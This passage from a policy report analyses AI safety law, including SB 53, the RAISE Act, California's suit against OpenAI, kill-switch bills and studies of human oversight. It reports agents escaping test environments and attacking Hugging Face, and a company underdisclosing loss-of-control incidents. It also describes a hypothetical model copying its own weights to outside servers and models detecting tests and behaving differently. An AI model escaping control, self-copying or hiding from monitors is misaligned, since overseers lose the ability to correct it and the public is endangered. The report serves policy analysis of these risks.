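The public will also learn little from the reports that companies do file. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from January 2027. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of a security hole could help an attacker.

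### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for warnings and tell anyone who uses it each month what the company has done in response.

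The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who notices strange network traffic while working on something else might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law.

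Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. They apply when a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

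A maximum penalty of $1 million is a weak deterrent for a company with billions in revenue. If a promised safeguard costs $50 million a year, the company would save money by breaking the promise unless it expected to pay the maximum penalty at least 50 times a year. The EU's maximum fine can be hundreds of times higher for a large company. Bad publicity and lawsuits may well worry a Californian developer more than the penalty does.

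### How do New York and Illinois compare?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The June version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, which SB 53 does not do (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. Those amendments, enacted in early 2026, replaced much of the text with language close to California's.

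| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as first passed | New York, RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group covered | Frontier developers with revenues above $500 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenues above $500 million |
| Level of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage | Same as California |
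| Safety framework | Must publish and follow | Must publish and follow | Must publish and follow |
| Ban on unsafe release | No | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for some employees | None of its own | None of its own |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
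| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The amendments removed the only duty in the table that set a minimum level of safety. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and gained an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services. A regulator with its own staff could matter more than small differences in wording, because somebody has to read the frameworks and notice when a company departs from them.

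Illinois followed with S.B. 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, groups it with SB 53, RAISE and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Singer and colleagues count the Illinois law among those that SB 53 inspired.

Similar state laws save companies some work, but each state receives its own reports. New York might receive a report of an incident 12 days before California does. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through a platform financial regulators already have. This would help states that can't afford their own specialists. All of these arrangements depend on whether Congress overrides state law.

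### Who would check the companies' work?

SB 53 makes a developer describe how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't require an audit. Two California bills from the 2025–26 session address this. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. SB 813 would set the standards that auditors apply, but could take effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

*SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a commission of seven people from business, universities, civil society, labour and government. The commission would write a minimum compliance standard for judging whether an AI system meets existing Californian law, and an advanced safety standard for judging whether it goes well beyond that. The advanced standard would cover foreseeable risks, the measures against them and the risk that remains.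 Auditors with enough expertise to judge systems against the advanced standard could become "independent verification organizations". Advocates of AI safety supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

An audit can only be as demanding as the standard it applies. If a company's framework allows break-outs in 5% of trials, an auditor checking compliance with SB 53 can confirm that the company stayed under 5% but has no legal basis to fail it for setting the limit too high. The advanced standard could supply a stricter test, but under SB 813 companies don't have to meet it, and failing to meet a standard would not by itself create liability.

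The committee also describes an Anthropic proposal to require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish its disagreements. It could criticise a weak framework, which an auditor checking only compliance could not. In 2024 Anthropic argued that it wasn't yet obvious what kind of testing regime would be appropriate, but by June 2026 it wanted independent evaluation to be mandatory.

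### What about errors in everyday decisions?

Robodebt would fall outside SB 53 even if the government had run it with a frontier model. The government collected about A$751 million (roughly US$500 million) through hundreds of thousands of separate decisions, and the total is half the law's US$1 billion threshold. Lowering the threshold wouldn't bring it under the law, because a model that wrongly identifies a debt is doing its assigned task badly, not making a weapon, committing a crime or evading control.

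The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing that May, contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decisions with frontier risks that were then "speculative and remote". In one of its examples, Toronto used a program to predict when bacteria made the water at public beaches unsafe. The developer claimed 90% accuracy, but wrong predictions kept the beaches open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe. Officials never overrode the program. In another example, the Ohio Risk Assessment System was built with data from only 452 defendants in Ohio, and several other states then used it on their own defendants.

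Other state rules cover part of this ground:

- **California** applies its employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools. From January 2027, its privacy rules will also require businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, to tell people and in many cases let them opt out.
- **Illinois** has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that discriminate, and requires them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring.
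- **New York City** requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools.

Most of these rules concern discrimination, so they would do little for someone whose only relevant characteristic is an irregular income. California's privacy rules apply to businesses but not to the state's benefits agencies. California requires an inventory of state agencies' high-risk automated systems, where people can see that a system exists but not whether it works. State law therefore deals with systematic error only piecemeal.

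### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, breaking its own internal policies and obstructing the state's investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

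The complaint's first page relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which dates from 1872. Both are older than SB 53, which the first page doesn't cite. SB 53 could still support the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice.

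Older law has advantages for the state. Bonta doesn't have to show a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. To prove deception, he only has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead people, whereas SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Most importantly, SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a financial penalty for a developer's safety failures. Under older law, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations.

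The suit also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than one maximum penalty under SB 53. But Californian courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

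OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The objection to being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta had incidents too. But it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI ignored warnings in the weeks before the attack, and improvements made afterwards can't show that the earlier safeguards were adequate.

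The Irreplaceable Education Fund, with Public Citizen and two other groups, has brought a similar private case against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as well as OpenAI (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private groups have more to prove than the state under this law, because they must show that they themselves lost money or property.

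The public nuisance claim may be the hardest part of Bonta's case. A public nuisance has to interfere with a right that many people share, and the July attack mainly harmed one company. Bonta therefore relies on the danger to anyone who uses an internet-connected computer. If the state wins, a judge could impose safeguards on OpenAI that the legislature has not required of any developer. They would bind only OpenAI, and if the company appeals, they would take effect only after years of litigation.

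### Is transparency the right first step?

AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, and because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. A test that seemed sensible in 2024 could easily have been useless by 2026, when agents were working in large groups. A company can update its framework in weeks, while a legislature may need a year to amend a statute.

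According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 writes into law what major companies already say they do. This means a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework when a rival gains ground. The law also applies to developers that had published little.

Disclosure doesn't set a minimum level of safety, because a company can publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and comply. California's legislature seems to have recognised this. It wrote in the introductory findings of SB 53 that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but none of the law's operative sections requires due care. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company would have to obey stricter rules, wrote in June 2026 that it was "time to go beyond transparency". He wanted compulsory tests by qualified outsiders for cybersecurity, biological weapons,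 loss of control and automated AI research.

Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be California's last AI law and call for stronger outside evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. (One contributor to that report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the 2025 California report and now works at Anthropic.) Singer and colleagues therefore differ from Amodei mainly on timing. Transparency was a reasonable first step in 2025, when legislators had little evidence from real incidents. Transparency alone is harder to defend after 2026, and SB 53 doesn't yet handle even that well. A developer should have to report any case in which its agents enter someone else's systems without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt.

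## When should a government be able to stop an AI model?

The most direct legal answer to loss of control is to make sure somebody can shut the AI system down. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave the shutdown decision to the developer. Several 2026 proposals would let a government make it in an emergency.

A shutdown power combines a company's technical means to stop its model, often called a "kill switch", with an official's legal authority to make the company use it. The switch alone is not enough. OpenAI was able to stop its agents in the summer of 2026, but for weeks the people who could have done so did not understand what the agents were doing. A company that has completely lost control of a model cannot obey an order to stop it, so officials have to act early, on incomplete evidence. A law has to settle what allows them to act, who decides, whether the shutdown must be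 tested beforehand, when the order ends and how the company can appeal.

### The improvised shutdown of June 2026

The US government has already caused a shutdown without a law designed for that purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

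Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, thinks this episode shows why a set procedure is necessary. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) writes that officials had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. He notes that US agencies can already take contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market.

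### What has been proposed?

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, went to committee the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is still in talks with her but has not formally signed on to the new version.

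| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides | What allows a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has occurred, such as interference with a shutdown, hiding from monitors, loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In committee | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
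| FRONTIER Act, revised | Put forward by Trahan | Federal government, with a new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government considers the model dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Sent to lawmakers in October | Commerce Department | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| California's recommendations | Published on 18 November, not yet law | The state | "An emergency" |
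| SAFE AI Act | Outline in November, now a discussion draft | Secretary of Commerce | "A serious and immediate danger" |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Lieu told CNBC in August 2026 that he wanted his bill passed that year (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*), but that now looks unlikely.

Anthropic's draft is known mainly from reporting by Politico. The draft would let the government block a model's launch if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the company and its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the company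 could pay them, as long as the payment did not affect their independence.

The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would create "targeted emergency authority" with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues think it is the strongest of the federal bills because government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other duties would start only after 18 months.

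Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, so the government could stop a release by withholding the licence.

### How California returned to the kill switch

SB 1047, which Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered two state agencies to work out how California could require this capability. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom also asked for advice on placing outside evaluators in AI companies, having independent experts check companies' safety frameworks, and making companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He gave the agencies until 16 November and had already raised the possibility of a special legislative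 session.

The resulting report goes further than the bill he vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent testers should check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should have verified plans for containing a model and shutting it down.
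- The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Standards for all companies would partly address Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. By November he had also signed SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent verification and AI auditors, and had told agencies to speed up their work on them. But the legislature would have to pass the new recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether they become law.

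### What would the company have to be able to do?

Lieu's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), describes the switch in the most detail. It would require a company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version.

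The duties would apply to a company that offers a model to others if it earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year and the computing power used to develop the model cost more than $100 million at market prices.

The bill does not expressly require companies to test the switch. The department would publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, and it would verify a shutdown only after ordering one. A company could therefore comply for years without ever trying its switch on a full-scale system. California's recommendation that shutdown plans be "verified" is better on this point, if the state turns it into regular drills.

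The government could fine a company that ignored an order up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a firm near the bill's revenue threshold, where a model earns about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earns $50 billion a year from a model, or about $137 million a day, could afford to pay the fine and carry on. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order. The July FRONTIER Act has a lower maximum fine, $10 million per violation per day, but makes wilful violations a crime, which executives would probably fear more than a fine.

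### How long would an order last?

Lieu's bill sets no expiry date for the order. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not reply within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The July FRONTIER Act is much more careful here. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require a full written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to state in each order what would end it. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where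 the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the company could go to court.

Keeping an order in force during an appeal is harsh on a company that turns out to be right, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose a model has escaped and the number of its copies doubles every 12 hours. In the five days that the Secretary has to answer a request under Lieu's bill, one copy would become

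2^10 = 1,024

An expiry date deals with the opposite danger, which is that officials leave an order in place because nobody has to defend it again.

### A model that has copied itself

Osprey is a hypothetical AI model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $300 million. Its developer earned $2 billion from it last year. While doing a routine job for a customer, Osprey gains access to its own weights and starts two copies on a cloud company's servers. No one is hurt. The developer says it has deleted both copies and closed the security hole.

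| Proposal | Could the government order a stop? |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably. The bill lists unauthorised access by a model to its own weights as loss of control, with no need for harm |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Only if the Secretary finds an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Only if the government judges Osprey dangerous |
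| Anthropic's draft | Probably not. It requires the same scale of harm, and the reported power is to block a launch, whereas Osprey is already on sale |
| California's recommendations | It depends on how the legislature defines an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act | Possibly, if officials doubt that the developer has found every copy |

Even under Lieu's bill, the answer is uncertain. A "loss-of-control scenario" requires the model to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The developer could argue that Osprey was pursuing the customer's goal by unacceptable means, much as OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test when they broke into Hugging Face. That argument would matter less if Osprey also hid the copies from a monitor, because concealment is a separate trigger.

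The developer's assurance should not be enough, since finding two copies does not prove there were only two. Lieu's bill would let the department demand documents and investigate. The July FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier with access to their records at any time, and the verifier would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. It would also make the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control a reportable incident. The government would probably learn about Osprey's escape under either bill, even if it could not yet order a stop under FRONTIER.

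Shutting down the developer's own version of Osprey would not affect a third copy on someone else's servers. The emergency orders in Lieu's bill bind the company that sells the model, and would not usually cover a cloud company that unknowingly hosts a copy. A sensible order would have the developer keep its records, restrict Osprey's access to the internet for a few days and help cloud companies look for copies. Lieu's bill is flexible enough to allow such an order to the developer, but it does not say who would direct the search on other companies' servers.

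### Would Lieu's bill have covered the incidents behind it?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face and to the weak safeguards on Anthropic's models, but the bill's wording might not have covered either. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test when they attacked. The department could reply that the test ended when the agents entered another company's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", but it doesn't require one for other structured tests.

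In the June case, researchers had found a weakness in a safeguard. A model that helps a user who has defeated its safeguards has not necessarily concealed anything or pursued a goal of its own. An emergency order also requires that an incident has occurred, so discovering a dangerous weakness would not be enough.

Congress could fix the first gap by making the exemption for tests end as soon as a model acts on a system outside the test. The emergency power in July's *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has no such exemption and covers a model's development and internal use. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers even the storage of a model. But the Secretary would have to expect very large harm before using the power.

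### Capping recursive self-improvement

A stop order applies to one model. If that model has already designed a more capable successor, the order may come too late, so some of the proposals would also limit the process that produces new models.

California would give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The SAFE AI Act would work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The more modest Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop later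 models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

Each kind of cap has a practical problem. A limit on capabilities needs a measure that companies cannot easily game. A limit on computing power is easier to check but becomes less effective as methods improve. If better methods make each computer three times as productive within a year, a company limited to the same number of computers gains as much as if it had tripled that number. A rule on human oversight avoids both problems, but a researcher who approves hundreds of AI-designed experiments a day may not be reviewing them. Monitoring would help officials choose among these limits, so it makes sense to start it immediately. But monitoring alone would not slow AI development, and officials who waited for good data before seeking the power to impose a cap might get that power too late.

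### Are the triggers too vague?

Lieu's bill treats any concealment of a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring mechanism as a covered incident. Read literally, this definition might include a coding agent leaving a failed step out of its log. The department could change which companies and models the bill covers, but it could not narrow the list of incidents.

A loose trigger is less worrying if the first response is mild, as some invented figures show. Suppose a full shutdown costs users and the developer $50 million a day for 14 days, or $700 million, and the harm to be prevented is $100 billion. The shutdown is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of that harm by more than

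$700 million / $100 billion = 0.7 percentage points

A restriction that costs $2 million a day comes to $28 million over 14 days, so it needs to cut the chance of harm by only 0.028 percentage points to be worthwhile. Weak evidence can therefore justify a mild restriction. Lieu's bill requires the response to be "proportionate", but it should also require the Secretary to give written reasons before the order takes effect, with a short exception for real emergencies.

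### Could an administration abuse the power?

The political appointees who would give these orders could shut down a model because its developer had criticised the president, or threaten a shutdown to win some other concession. Foreign governments worry too. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions that in July the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, asked US diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch" over technology that other countries use.

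Lieu answers that officials improvise when they have no procedure, as they did in June. This is a good answer only if the new procedure replaces the improvised ones. Under the July FRONTIER Act it largely would, because an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Lieu's bill has no such clause, so an administration could choose between the new power and export controls. Orders under Lieu's bill also never expire, and a company must first appeal to the Secretary who issued the order. The bill does require a report to Congress on each order, which might embarrass an administration but would not end the order.

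Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their models. The poll does not show that voters want the current or next administration to control when that happens.

### What about people who depend on the model?

When Anthropic suspended two models in June, every customer lost access because the government was worried about some customers. A suspension would do more harm to a hospital or a power company that had built a model into its daily work, and the harm would grow as such organisations came to rely on the model more. An administration might then hesitate to stop a model it believed was dangerous.

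Lieu's bill would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backups, and a company that receives an order would have to warn its users where practicable. An earlier version of the same model is the easiest backup, but it may share the fault that led to the order. Hospitals and power companies would be safer if they had to keep a way of working without the model, as many already do for power cuts. Judging by their sponsors' descriptions, none of the federal proposals would require this.

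### What about models that anyone can download?

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Lieu's bill mostly avoids this problem because it covers models that companies offer through a hosted service or something similar. Lieu told CNBC that he was concerned about "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the trained model to themselves. The department may consider how companies release their models when it updates which ones are covered, but no rule could give it a way to shut down every downloaded copy.

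After a downloadable model is published, officials could still tell large cloud companies to stop running it, which would limit what it could do at scale. Otherwise, they can act effectively only before publication. For these models, the case for a kill switch is therefore a case for a check before release, such as the licence in the MONITOR Act. Mistakenly refusing release also does more harm with these models, because researchers and small companies use them so that nobody can cut them off.

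### Do the thresholds wait for a catastrophe?

Anthropic's draft concerns the risk of 50 deaths, so the government could act before anyone was hurt. The July FRONTIER Act works in the same way. Tom's Hardware's headline on the draft wrongly suggests that 50 people would have to die first.

A government would struggle to prove that a model is dangerous enough to stop, because nobody can calculate the chance that an escaped model will cause $1 billion of damage, and the company's lawyers would point this out in court. ARI objected that the July FRONTIER Act lets developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models. The emergency power limits that discretion, but only once the danger is "imminent", when it may already be too late to stop the model. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also argues that the government must always keep its own authority to act, even when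 private auditors do most of the checking.

A model's conduct is easier to prove than the risk it poses. Logs can show that Osprey copied itself or disabled a monitor, even if no one can prove what would have happened next. Congress could combine the two July bills so that officials could restrict a model for a few days on proof of such conduct, but would need a written finding of catastrophic risk to shut it down for longer. In Osprey's case, officials could then restrict the model while they checked the developer's account, and would have to lift the restriction if the account was true.

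## Do the required safeguards reduce the risks?

An order to stop an AI model is useful only if someone has noticed a problem. Current laws and proposals rely mainly on four ways to detect problems: human review of a system's output, tests before release, incident reports and outside audits. The case for mandatory safeguards depends on at least some of these working. Researchers have measured how well several of them catch systematic errors, with mixed results. Much of the evidence on whether they would catch a loss of control comes from other industries.

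### Can people catch a machine's mistakes?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. This oversight depends on a person being able to tell when the system is wrong. Automation bias makes this harder. People miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or they follow the machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When it failed to flag an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who watched the gauges without an aid.

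Professionals make the same kind of mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 80% of the images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, though there were only five radiologists in that group, and they still misrated more than half of the images with a wrong suggestion.

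Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial with a language model, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who were already trained to use AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. No group worked without AI, so the gap combines the damage from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

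Not every study finds that people follow algorithms more readily than human experts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, in which participants showed no such tendency. This is only mildly reassuring, because an official who defers equally to all advice will still pass on the algorithm's errors.

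Better AI systems can also make errors harder for reviewers to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same pattern holds for officials who check AI decisions, they will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

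How well a person and an AI perform together matters more than the error rate of either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was. The experiments used systems from before mid-2023, and today's models are the better judge on many more tasks.

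All of these experiments concern wrong answers, so they bear mainly on systematic error. For loss of control, the first obstacle is speed. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about a week in July 2026. A person who spent one minute on each would have needed

70,000 / 60 ≈ 1,167 hours

or about 29 working weeks. People can oversee agents on that scale only with software that picks out what to read, and then the oversight is only as good as the software.

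### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies and concluded that most rely on people to provide oversight that the evidence suggests they cannot provide. He argued that the policies then legitimise flawed systems. An agency that might have hesitated to let a program judge benefit claims can go ahead, because an official will nominally make the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame that official instead of the people who chose the program.

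The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits this argument quite well. Officials examined the applications that the risk model flagged, so people were involved throughout, but families still received ruinous repayment demands.

A small calculation shows when the harm from legitimacy outweighs the benefit of review. Suppose a program makes 50,000 decisions a year and 2% are wrong, which is 1,000 errors. Reviewers catch 30% of them and 700 remain. If the promise of review persuades the agency to use the program for 100,000 decisions, 1,400 errors remain. In general, if reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the total falls only if the number of decisions grows by a factor of less than

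1 / (1 − *c*)

which is about 1.43 here. The calculation leaves out the errors that clerks would have made in the extra 50,000 cases. If clerks are wrong more than 1.4% of the time, the expansion still reduces errors overall.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt it. This is stricter than most existing rules. It would also delay useful systems, and an agency could probably find a study to support whatever it wanted to do. But Green is right to require evidence, since most oversight rules don't require anyone to check whether the reviewers catch errors.

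### What makes review better?

The point at which people see an AI's advice is one of the easier things to change. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before forming their own judgement. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested related designs with 199 people, such as making users wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. But people liked the most effective designs least, so an agency that went by staff satisfaction would choose a less effective one.

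*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which prevents a failure before or while it happens, from oversight, which often detects failures afterwards or sets policy. It warns that a person who merely approves a computer's decisions provides a "veneer" of oversight. Reviewers need to understand the system well enough to recognise a failure, and they need enough time and authority to act on it. In the worst government cases, reviewers lacked the authority. Australia's tribunal understood what was wrong with Robodebt but could correct only one debt at a time.

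An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in their work. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If reviewers catch 60 of 200 planted errors, the agency knows that its review stops roughly 30% of errors of that kind. A law could require this test and set a minimum score, which would give inspectors a way to check for "effective oversight".

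### Why is passing a test weak evidence?

Testing works best against systematic error, because the tester often knows the right answer, but the test still has to measure the right thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test of those predictions would have missed its racial bias. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, and the program therefore ranked Black patients as less in need. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

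Another problem with tests for loss of control is that the model may behave differently when it recognises one. Similarly, software in Volkswagen diesel cars detected laboratory tests and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which engineers discovered by measuring exhaust there. People at Volkswagen wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

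The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of new models are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and passes all the safe ones. After a pass, the chance that a model is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

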